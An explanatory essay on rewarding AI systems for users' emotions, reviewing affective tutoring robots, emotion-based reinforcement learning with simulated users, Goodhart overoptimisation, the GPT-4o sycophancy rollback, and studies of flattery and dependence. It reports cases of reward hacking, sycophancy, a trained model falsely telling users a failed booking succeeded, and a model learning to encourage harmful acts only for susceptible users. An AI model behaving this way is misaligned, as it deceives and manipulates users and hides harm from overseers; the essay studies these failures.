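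Two experiments used children's facial reactions to choose how a robot should encourage them. In *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, a robot played a language game with children on a tablet. Its reward combined the valence and engagement that software read from each child's face. Li and colleagues report that the robot worked with 34 preschool children over two months and adapted its encouragement to each of them. The robot was meant to help children learn more in the long run, but its reward measured their facial expressions. A tutor with such a reward could earn a high score by keeping the lessons easy.

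The other robot was a chess companion, and its reward was the change in a child's valence from before the robot's supportive remark to after it. This is better than rewarding the valence itself, because the robot isn't rewarded just because a child was already cheerful. It would still be rewarded if the child cheered up for another reason, such as winning a piece.

Natasha Jaques and her colleagues applied a similar idea to drawings in *Learning via social awareness* (2018). They showed people sketches from a program called Sketch RNN while a webcam recorded their faces, and software scored amusement, contentment, surprise, sadness and concentration. Because people's resting faces differ, the researchers compared each score with that person's own average. They then adjusted the program to produce sketches that it predicted would get more positive reactions. New viewers rated these sketches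 more highly and showed more positive expressions. A viewer's immediate pleasure is a large part of what makes a drawing good, so rewarding that pleasure was less likely to conflict with the goal of making good drawings.

Conversation is harder because an untrained program can upset people while it is learning. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, avoided this by collecting conversations first and training on the recordings. This let them calculate several rewards from the same conversations, using signals such as the sentiment of people's replies, without asking anyone to rate the program. In live conversations, their method did significantly better than earlier ways of learning from recordings, though this tested the learning method more than emotion as a goal.

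### A simulated user's mood

Training a language model by reinforcement learning takes many conversations, so researchers now often use simulated users, which are language models that play a person and report that person's feelings. The clearest example is *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Tencent. Each simulated user has a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply from the model in training, the simulated user works out how the reply would make its character feel, writes down the reasons and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

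The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, on 500 scenarios involving problems such as academic stress and conflicts with other people. They compared two standard algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far the model can change in one update, which helps to keep learning stable. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model produce several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the others:

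A = (r − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The model becomes more likely to produce attempts with a positive advantage (A) and less likely to produce those with a negative one.

The model's average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2 when it was trained with PPO and instructed to think before each reply. With GRPO, the score reached 72.0. The share of conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76% before training to 9% after training with PPO. The best version came close to Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.4, but on ordinary small talk it scored only 62.1, compared with 83.3 for Gemini.

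Wang and colleagues call these rewards "verifiable", by analogy with training on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. The analogy is weak because a mathematics checker compares an answer with the correct one, while the simulator's score is based only on its own account of how an invented person would feel. It is useful that people can inspect the simulator's reasoning, but the score describes a feeling that nobody has. DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so the jump to 79.2 partly reflects how well the trained model learned to score well with DeepSeek-V3's characters.

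Wang and colleagues report that the scores correlate strongly with a psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of how empathetic individual replies are. They also argue that the model did not simply learn to write longer replies. Both points suggest that the conversations became more supportive, though a supportive conversation may not solve the user's problem.

The training also changed the kind of help the model gave. Praise and expressions of deep empathy became much more common, while advice and analysis of the user's problem stayed rare. On a scale from −5 (focused on solutions) to 5 (focused on empathy), the model's replies moved from well below zero to about 4. This is probably better for someone who wants to be heard. But if the household assistant's owner were upset about an eviction notice, they would also need to know the deadline for an appeal.

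The simulated users' temperament strongly affected the results. The researchers made a stricter version of these users, who revealed less about their feelings and accepted 33% of the model's supportive strategies instead of 52%. Models trained with the stricter users did worse, even when tested on them. On the ordinary test, the model that thought before replying scored 66.4 instead of 79.2, and the one that did not scored 19.8 instead of 61.7. A likely reason is that users who are hard to please give a weak model too few successes to learn from. Designers therefore have a practical reason to choose simulated users who are fairly easy to please, whether or not real users are like that.

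### Credit for each reply

A single reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which replies helped. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, address this by using the changes in the simulated user's state after every reply. Their simulator tracks two numbers from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the user's relationship with the model. The credit for a single reply is

c = ½ × (fall in negative emotion ÷ 100) + ½ × (rise in relationship ÷ 100)

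and the advantage for that reply is

A = A(conversation) + 15 × (c − average c in the conversation)

where A(conversation) is the ordinary GRPO advantage from the final result. Suppose three replies have credits of 0.10, −0.05 and 0.04, so that the average is 0.03, and the conversation as a whole has an advantage of 0.5. The replies then get advantages of 1.55, −0.70 and 0.65. The model learns to avoid the second reply even though the conversation went well. Subtracting the average means that the adjustments add up to zero, so they move credit between replies without making the whole conversation look better.

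On the resulting test, 0 means the user's state has not changed, 100 means a realistic good outcome for the scenario, and −100 means a clear failure. The method raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to 22.4. Without the credit for each reply, the score reached only −4.9. The larger Qwen3-32B rose from 3.4 to 28.7.

The final score also stops rising once the user reaches the realistic outcome, so the model gets no more reward for making a bereaved user cheerful than for leaving them somewhat comforted. Few of the other rewards have this useful limit. But the score depends only on the user's emotion and relationship with the model, even in scenarios where the model is supposed to refuse an unreasonable demand, and it has no separate term for whether the model refused. All 15 models tested before training scored below zero in these scenarios, and the trained 8B model reached only 0.2.

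Zhu and colleagues also tested how much the results depended on which model simulated the user, which is the main strength of their paper. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max ranked third of the 15 models when it simulated the users itself, but eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second with itself as the simulator and tenth with Qwen3-Max. The 8B model trained with Qwen3-Max kept most of its gain when DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulated the users, scoring 16.6. But that score would have ranked only about tenth among the original 15, whereas its score with Qwen3-Max would have ranked second. The model had learned something general about comforting people, but also something specific to the users Qwen3-Max simulated.

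People's judgements gave the simulators some support. The researchers collected more than 4,000 comparisons from annotators who talked to two models and chose the one that handled a scenario better. Their ranking of the models correlated at 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's and 0.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. However, the annotators were acting out scenarios and compared the original models, so the comparisons don't show whether people would prefer the trained ones.

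### Comfort and clear thinking

A user may feel better without understanding their problem any better. Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, therefore use separate rewards for emotional relief and for what they call cognitive growth, such as seeing a situation differently or planning what to do. Their simulator gives more weight to comfort when a user is very agitated or very flat, and to guidance when arousal is moderate, because psychological theories suggest that people are most open to guidance at moderate arousal.

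Suppose an upset user's weights are 0.8 for comfort and 0.2 for guidance. A reply that raises the emotional score by 10 and the cognitive score by 5 earns 8 + 1 = 9. If the emotional score still rises by 10 but the cognitive score falls by 5, the method switches to equal weights, and the reward is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 instead of the 7 it would have been with the original weights. This makes it harder for the model to earn a high reward by soothing people in ways that leave them more confused. The method also counts a reply's effects over the next two turns, since good advice may take a while to help.

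The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, the model that Wang and colleagues had used, and compared the two approaches:

| Training | Emotional score | Cognitive score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1 | 56.7 |
| Emotion reward from Wang and colleagues | 74.0 | 59.8 |
| Separate rewards from Bo and colleagues | 88.9 | 69.3 |

The emotion reward raised the emotional score by about 13 points but the cognitive score by only 3. This is some of the best evidence that rewarding a user's mood improves other kinds of help much less. The comparison favours the new method, though, because it was trained with the same simulator used in the test. When the researchers changed how the simulated users' needs shifted, the new method's average lead over the emotion reward across the two scores shrank from 12.2 points to 3.5.

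Four annotators also read whole conversations and preferred the new method on most criteria. For a more realistic test, the researchers used a collection of counselling dialogues and had the models' replies scored for qualities such as empathy and guidance. These tests help show that the replies read well, but the people judging them were not the ones who needed support.

### Effects on other abilities

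Emotion training has done little damage to other skills on standard tests. The rows below show percentage scores before and after training. The two papers used different tests, so their rows are not comparable.

| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B with PPO | 77.8 → 76.6 | 26.7 → 28.0 | 70.4 → 68.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B with GRPO | 70.0 → 67.9 | 86.0 → 87.8 | 90.4 → 90.1 |
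| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B with GRPO | 73.3 → 69.6 | 89.0 → 89.0 | 89.9 → 89.1 |

Bo and colleagues likewise found no clear loss in mathematics or general knowledge. The small falls in mathematics are consistent but may not matter much in practice. More importantly, tests without an emotional user can't show whether a model that can still solve problems will do so when pleasing the user is easier.

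*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, because its system helps people find and book things and each conversation therefore has a checkable result. A simulated user reacts to several possible replies to the same message, and a positive emotion counts as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. The "emotion advantage" then compares each reply with the others, as GRPO does. If four replies produce 1, 0, 0 and −1, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. A reply that moves an angry user to neutral can therefore earn a high reward if the other replies would have left them angry.

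The researchers used PPO to train Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, with different rewards. Sentiment is the simulated user's average emotion during the conversation, and errors are details that the reply left out or made up:

| Reward | Tasks completed | Sentiment | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Emotion only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Task completion only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
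| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

The model trained only on emotion had the happiest simulated users but completed the fewest tasks. Feng and colleagues suggest that it could please the simulator with replies that left out or made up information. A person might be delighted to hear that their hotel is booked and learn only on arrival, after the model has been rewarded, that it isn't. Adding a reward for completing the task corrected this, and the model trained with both rewards completed more tasks than models trained with either one alone.

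The harm from the emotion reward varied by model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, training on emotion alone raised task completion from 47.5% to 49.8%, although errors still increased. Models trained on the same reward can evidently learn different ways of pleasing the user, which makes the reward's side effects hard to predict.

### How real people felt

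Feng and colleagues also asked real people how they felt, which the other language-model experiments did not do. Paid workers recruited online completed tasks with the system and then rated their feelings on a five-point scale. The average was 4.22 for the system trained on both rewards, 4.05 for a version without emotion features or reinforcement learning, and 3.86 for an older system that also used emotion rewards. Only the difference from the older system is reported as statistically significant.

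This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the emotion reward, because the 4.05 version also lacked the reward for completing tasks. The trained system asked for clarification in 73% of conversations, against 53% for that version, so people may have liked it partly because it understood them better. The workers also had no stake in the bookings. Their ratings reflect their mood just after a short exercise, and nobody asked them later whether the system had affected their lives.

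### Voice products

Companies could in principle train on real users' reactions at a much larger scale. Hume AI, which sells voice software, says on its product page, *Emotional intelligence for any application*, that its voice interface learns from users' reactions by "optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". Elsewhere, the company describes the interface as optimised for user satisfaction through "reinforcement learning for human expression", and says it recognises frustration, excitement, hesitation and 48 other emotional expressions in speech. According to the company's blog post *emotional intelligence is a training time property not a prompt*, developers training voice models can also use its emotion measurements as a reward signal.

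These statements closely resemble Hibbard's proposal, but they are marketing claims. They omit the reward formula, the weight given to users' expressions, and any comparison of users' feelings before and after the training. They are therefore evidence of what the company wants to achieve, but not evidence that its users are happier.

Other voice systems that sound emotional don't learn from users' feelings. In *Self-EmoQ*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) train a system to choose the emotion in its own voice. Its reward depends on whether the choice matches labels in existing dialogues and on a score from GPT-4o, so the system can learn to sound sympathetic without any information about whether the listener feels better.

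## What goes wrong when a system is optimised to please its users?

Training a system to please people often helps them at first, because the behaviour that pleases people is usually much the same as the behaviour that helps them. With more training, the system can please people more without helping them more. This is overoptimisation, which means pushing a proxy so far that the thing it stood for stops improving or gets worse. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Most of the evidence comes from chatbots and people's ratings of them, so applying it to emotion read from faces and voices takes some inference.

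### Choosing by a noisy score

Suppose the household assistant can choose among many ways for its owner to spend the evening. Each has a true value V for the owner, and the recogniser's score U is that value plus an error X:

U = V + X

Let V and X be independent of each other and normally distributed, so that each follows a bell curve around an average of 0. The standard deviation is 1 for the true value and 2 for the error. If an evening scores u, its expected true value is

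E[V | U = u] = u × 1² ÷ (1² + 2²) = 0.2u

The 0.2 is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between evenings. An evening that scores 5 points above average is therefore, on average, only 1 point better for the owner, and the other 4 points are error. Giving the assistant more evenings to choose from makes the best score much higher but helps the owner less:

| Evenings to choose from | Average score of the top-scoring one | Its expected true value |
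|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

The designers would be disappointed if they believed the scores, but this is not yet overoptimisation, because the owner would still gain from every extra option.

Larger errors can remove the gain altogether. Suppose that once in 10,000 evenings a flickering lamp makes the recogniser give a score of 1,000. An assistant searching for the highest scores will learn to make the lamp flicker, which does nothing for the owner. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value of cases scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all cases as the threshold rises.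 If the error has thin enough tails and is independent of the true value, the expected true value keeps rising, as it does in the table.

Developers of language models usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour. This penalty may not help if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model could behave normally 999 times in 1,000 and receive a mistaken score of 1,000 the other time, which would raise its average reward by about 1 while hardly changing its overall behaviour.

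Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of pieces of text. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which is reassuring. But their guarantee also requires the error to be independent of the true value, and they think it probably isn't in practice. In one of their examples, the standard deviations are still 1 and 2, but errors occur only in ordinary cases, those whose true value is within 1 point of the average. The highest scores come almost entirely from ordinary cases with large positive errors, because exceptional cases are much rarer. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the expected true value as the score rises. With normal errors the limit is actually 1, the top of the ordinary range, but either way the expected true value stops rising however high the score goes. Dependence of this general kind may explain a 2023 finding by Leo Gao,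 John Schulman and Jacob Hilton that training too hard on a reward model eventually lowered the true quality of a language model's answers.

### What the reward leaves out

A reward can also cause harm when it contains no errors but omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who values several features of the world and a robot whose reward covers only some of them. More of any feature is better for the person, but the robot doesn't have the resources to increase them all at once. It keeps changing the world until its reward is as high as possible.

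They proved that every such reward eventually leaves the person worse off than any chosen level if two conditions hold. The first is, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or bad. The second is that a feature missing from the reward can become bad enough to cause this harm before it reaches its minimum. As long as some of the missing feature is left, the robot can take a little more of it and use the resources for something that brings reward.

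Suppose an assistant has 10 hours a week to divide between entertaining its owner (x hours) and helping with letters, bills and doctors (y hours), and the benefit to the owner is √x + √y. With 2 hours of entertainment, the benefit is 4.2. Increasing entertainment to 5 hours raises the benefit to 4.5. But an assistant rewarded only for entertainment would increase it to 10 hours, where the benefit is 3.2, lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in an example about recommending online content, whichever two of four valued features they included in the reward.

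The theorem is a serious warning because it holds whatever method the robot uses to optimise, but it depends on assumptions that may not hold. If entertaining the owner took no time away from the letters, the owner would lose nothing. Many real systems stop training long before they reach the maximum. In my example the loss is also limited, because the assistant can't spend less than zero hours on the letters.

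### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. It changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day, because the update was too sycophantic. A sycophantic language model flatters users or agrees with them more than is warranted. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

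OpenAI trains its models with rewards for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT-4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

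Users' approval also made the problem harder to catch. Before the full release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over such concerns even when users' ratings look good.

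We can't tell how much of the change came from the thumbs-up signal, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. But measuring approval more accurately would probably not have prevented the mistake, since many users really did approve.

### Learning whom to manipulate

A model that can tell its users apart may learn to please each one differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in most scenarios. When the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, it learned that behaviour within a few rounds of training. In therapy-like conversations, it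 encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted to hear that. When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure, the model said the booking had succeeded. Feng and colleagues suspected that their own emotion-trained system gave the same kind of false good news.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background details and encouraged only them, and still advised everyone else properly. A calculation with invented numbers shows why targeting these users increases the reward. Suppose that 98 of 100 users reward honest advice with 1 point and encouragement with 0, and the other two do the opposite. Honest advice for everyone scores 98 points, encouragement for everyone scores 2, and giving each user what they reward scores 100. The average rating rises only from 0.98 to 1, so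 developers watching the average would hardly notice.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often failed to detect the problem. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on those tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking scenario the model learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying.

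All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose scenarios in which they expected trouble. The experiment therefore shows what this kind of training can produce, not how often it happens in products. The results for the 2% are still worrying because the problem could arise even if only a small minority of real users rewarded bad advice.

### Flattery and users' judgement

Experiments show that flattery can affect how people see their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In the paper's most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot judged themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point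 scale, and were about half a point less willing to make amends, for instance by apologising. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that they rated its replies about 9% higher for quality.

This is good evidence that people can prefer a chatbot that makes them less willing to apologise. But the researchers had only one side of each conflict, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiment also compared two chatbots with each other, so it doesn't show whether the flattering one was worse than no chatbot.

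Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did compare using a chatbot with not using one, and got a more favourable result. Each of 1,500 people made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with no chatbot. It also made answers more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer. A version designed to be more flattering brought choices together less, but still didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot did. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

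Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learned something from the arguments and allowed for the flattery. That is plausible for an investment, but users may find it harder to allow for flattery in a quarrel with a friend, where the chatbot has heard only their account.

People may also fail to notice flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving technical problems, users were largely unaware of how sycophancy affected the chatbot's answers. One participant blamed their poor performance on their own uninformed questions.

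More flattery does not always bring more approval. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, likewise found that adding flattery to an ordinary model did not significantly improve its ratings. But reducing flattery lowered approval. Naveed and Fain instructed one version to put accuracy before agreement, and when simulated users challenged its answers, it was 82% accurate, compared with 60% for the ordinary version. About 400 people then used one of four versions to discuss policy questions or get feedback on their emails. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. It also made no detectable difference to how often people changed their opinions or how good their final emails were, so these tasks did not show that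 its users were better off.

Rewarding approval may therefore produce the amount of flattery users like best, rather than ever more of it. For many users, that amount seems close to what ordinary models already provide, and it makes answers somewhat less accurate.

### Loneliness and dependence over several weeks

Ratings given straight after a conversation can miss effects that take weeks to appear. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with users more or less strongly. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the more distant ones, but by the twentieth the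 difference was 4 points. Over the month, the relationship-seeking versions left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation and about 6 points sadder that conversations had ended. They had no discernible effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection.

A reward based on the first few conversations would thus have favoured warmth that people enjoyed less over time and that had no measurable benefit for their health. The average also hid the roughly 23% of participants who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as signs of dependence.

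Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied chatbot flattery over three weeks with 1,364 people. People with a flattering chatbot felt more understood by it than people with a neutral one did. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale. This difference is small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so the finding needs repeating. The flattered group spent no less time with other people and were no less willing to admit that they might be wrong. When 500 other people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 55% chose to continue with the flattering one.

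OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a larger trial of ChatGPT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups.

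The effects were small and mixed. After allowing for time spent, people who used either voice were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who used text, and slightly less lonely (by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4). The engaging voice did at least as well as the neutral one, although it was designed to be more expressive and people used it for longest. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended conversations did.

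People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. This is the trial's most quoted result, but nobody assigned people to longer or shorter use, so heavy use may cause loneliness, or people who are becoming lonely may use the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

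Results outside trials are also mixed. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites studies in which AI companions eased loneliness, especially for isolated people, and others in which heavy use displaced human contact. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) claims in its title that sustained companionship predicts lower wellbeing through less human interaction. But among people who kept using social chatbots, intensity of use had almost no direct link with later wellbeing (−0.02).

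Strong effects may be concentrated in a few people. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. An average over all users could easily miss harm to this group.

### Smiling for the camera

People also change their behaviour when they are measured, which can ruin the measurement even if the system doesn't manipulate anyone. In 2020, a Canon subsidiary fitted its Beijing office with doors that opened when people smiled, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). This gave staff a reason to smile whatever their mood.

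If the staff normally smile at the same rates as the owner in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, they smile 17.5% of the time, and a smile raises the probability that they are happy from 30% to 60%. Once a door requires a smile, they might smile 95% of the time in front of it, whether happy or not. The recorded smiles increase more than fivefold, but a smile now leaves the probability of happiness at 30%, so a recogniser trained before the doors were installed would overestimate how happy the staff are.

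Emotional labour means managing one's feelings or expressions as part of a job. Arlie Hochschild introduced the idea in *The Managed Heart* (1983), drawing largely on research with flight attendants at Delta Air Lines. She distinguished surface acting, in which workers change only their expression, from deep acting, in which they try to feel what they show. Delta's trainers encouraged deep acting, for example by asking attendants to think of the cabin as their own living room. Ute Hülsheger and Anna Schewe pooled 95 studies in *On the Costs and Benefits of Emotional Labor* (2011) and found that workers who did more surface acting tended to have worse wellbeing and lower job satisfaction. Most such studies can't show whether surface acting makes workers unhappy, because unhappy workers also have more to hide. But if it does, an AI rewarded for smiles could get people to smile more while making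 them less happy.

In a study of 3,878 people in 19 countries, Nicholas Coles and colleagues reported in 2022 that copying a smile made people feel slightly happier. Such a small effect would hardly make up for having to act cheerful all day at work.

The owner of the household assistant might also start performing, even without an employer. If the robot brings coffee sooner when its owner smiles, the owner will learn to smile to get coffee. The smile then works well as a request and may help the robot serve its owner better, but it no longer shows how the owner feels. The museum visitors did something similar when they exaggerated their expressions to train Li and colleagues' game-playing program.

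### From ratings to faces and voices

The mathematics applies to any score with errors or omissions, including one from a camera. Errors in emotion recognition may be heavy-tailed or depend on the true value, but this has to be checked for each recogniser, and Kwa and colleagues ran their tests only on text. Many recognisers give scores within fixed limits, such as 0 to 1, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. Even with a bounded reward, errors can still depend on the true value, and the reward can still leave out the owner's health.

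The evidence about pleased users applies less directly to a reward based on expressions. A thumbs-up is a deliberate judgement, while people often smile before they have thought about anything. Someone who enjoys a compliment but distrusts it might smile and then press thumbs-down, so rewarding expressions could encourage flattery even more than rewarding ratings does. But a face or a voice might also show boredom or irritation that a polite user would leave out of a rating. Nobody in these studies trained a chatbot on users' faces, so both possibilities are guesses. The mood reports in Kirk and colleagues' trial are the closest to the signal that the proposal needs, and they favoured the relationship-seeking versions.

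A camera may also make it easier to target susceptible users. The model in Williams and colleagues' experiment identified them from a few lines of text. A household robot would see the same people's reactions every day and could learn who responds to praise and who responds to reassurance, which it would also need to know to be a good companion.

### The case for moderate optimisation

Despite these problems, designers can take into account whether people are pleased. In the first example, choosing the best-scoring of 10 evenings gives the owner almost half the benefit of choosing from 1,000, with far less reliance on extreme scores. OpenAI still describes the thumbs-down as a useful sign that something has gone wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several papers that discuss limiting how hard a system optimises when its objective may be wrong.

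Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved a more hopeful result. If people reward the robot for the features that would currently benefit them most for the resources used, and the robot moves slowly and wastes nothing, small increases in the reward do make people better off. People can keep gaining by revising the reward as their needs change, until every feature would benefit them equally for the resources used. In the example of the 10 hours, the designers would reward only the first 5 hours of entertainment, because each further hour would be worth more spent on letters and bills.

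It is hard to know when to stop optimising, because the reward keeps rising after the benefit has started to fall. Designers need a separate measure that they don't train on, such as asking the owner every month how things are going. They also need to allow enough time for problems to appear. OpenAI recognised the flattery in GPT-4o within a few days, but Kirk and colleagues needed weeks to see people's enjoyment fade while their attachment grew.

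These checks are still needed when an assistant behaves moderately. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people became most attached to the moderately relationship-seeking versions of the AI, and the most intense versions put them off. An assistant trained lightly, with its owner's smiles as the reward, could end up with that level of warmth, and its owner would have no obvious reason to complain.

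## Would a much better recogniser of happiness solve the problem?

A much better recogniser would correct many of the errors described so far, such as mistaking a polite smile for a happy one. From 2003 to 2008, Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about whether such a recogniser would make happiness safe to reward. Hibbard has since proved right on part of the dispute, because language models classify strange cases much as people do. But learned classifiers and reward models can still give high scores to absurd inputs when another program searches for them, which is closer to what Yudkowsky feared.

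### From mannequins to smiley faces

The dispute began on a mailing list in May 2003, when Hibbard criticised the safety guidelines of Yudkowsky's employer, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He wanted governments to regulate the values of powerful machines. Yudkowsky replied that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the real danger was that someone would get a definition wrong by accident. He challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific rule. Hibbard suggested that any sufficiently powerful learning machine should start with human happiness as its only value. Experts on human behaviour would train the happiness recogniser.

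Yudkowsky answered that a euphoria drug would satisfy this rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work well until it could replace people with mannequins, so earlier tests would not reveal the problem.

Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would have a model of the world for predicting the long-term effects of its actions. It would learn that happiness goes with friends, freedom and enough food, and that unhappiness goes with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He wrote that a baby starts with simple values about warmth, milk and smiles, which grow into a much richer love for its mother. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

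A better model of the world does not change what a machine is rewarded for. If the recogniser scores recorded laughter as highly as real laughter, an accurate model will predict that the tape recorder brings the same reward for less effort. Hibbard would refuse the doll because he cared about his wife as well as the sound of her voice.

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter published in 2008. He quoted Hibbard's 2001 column and imagined a neural network that had learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. If this network supplied a superintelligence's reward, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" Tiny pictures need very little material, so a machine that counted them as smiles could produce far more smiles that way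 than by pleasing people.

Hibbard objected that by the time engineers could build a superintelligence, they could also build recognisers that were more accurate than people and would not be fooled by tiny smiley faces. In his public reply, he accused Yudkowsky of making contradictory assumptions by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to distinguish a smiley face from a human face.

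### Telling things apart and sorting them

Yudkowsky thought this objection assumed that the AI could review its own program, notice the mistake and reject it. "The AI *is* the code", he wrote. If the code counts smiley faces as smiles, there is no separate intelligence to object.

Yudkowsky then distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them. Any program can tell two pictures apart by checking whether their pixels match. Classifying them means deciding which ones belong together, and the pixels alone don't determine that. A superintelligence would see the difference between a smiley face and a human face, but its reward function might still count both as smiles.

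Suppose the household assistant's recogniser scores a grinning doll on the sofa as a happy person. The assistant can easily tell the doll from a person, but it still gets a reward for turning the doll towards the camera. A cleverer assistant with the same recogniser would only discover this sooner.

Hibbard replied that people agree about most classifications, which is how they understand one another. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. Almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face is not a human being, so the machine would too. This was his best argument, because he explained how a machine could learn the right categories instead of assuming that any intelligent machine would have them.

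### How many concepts fit the same examples

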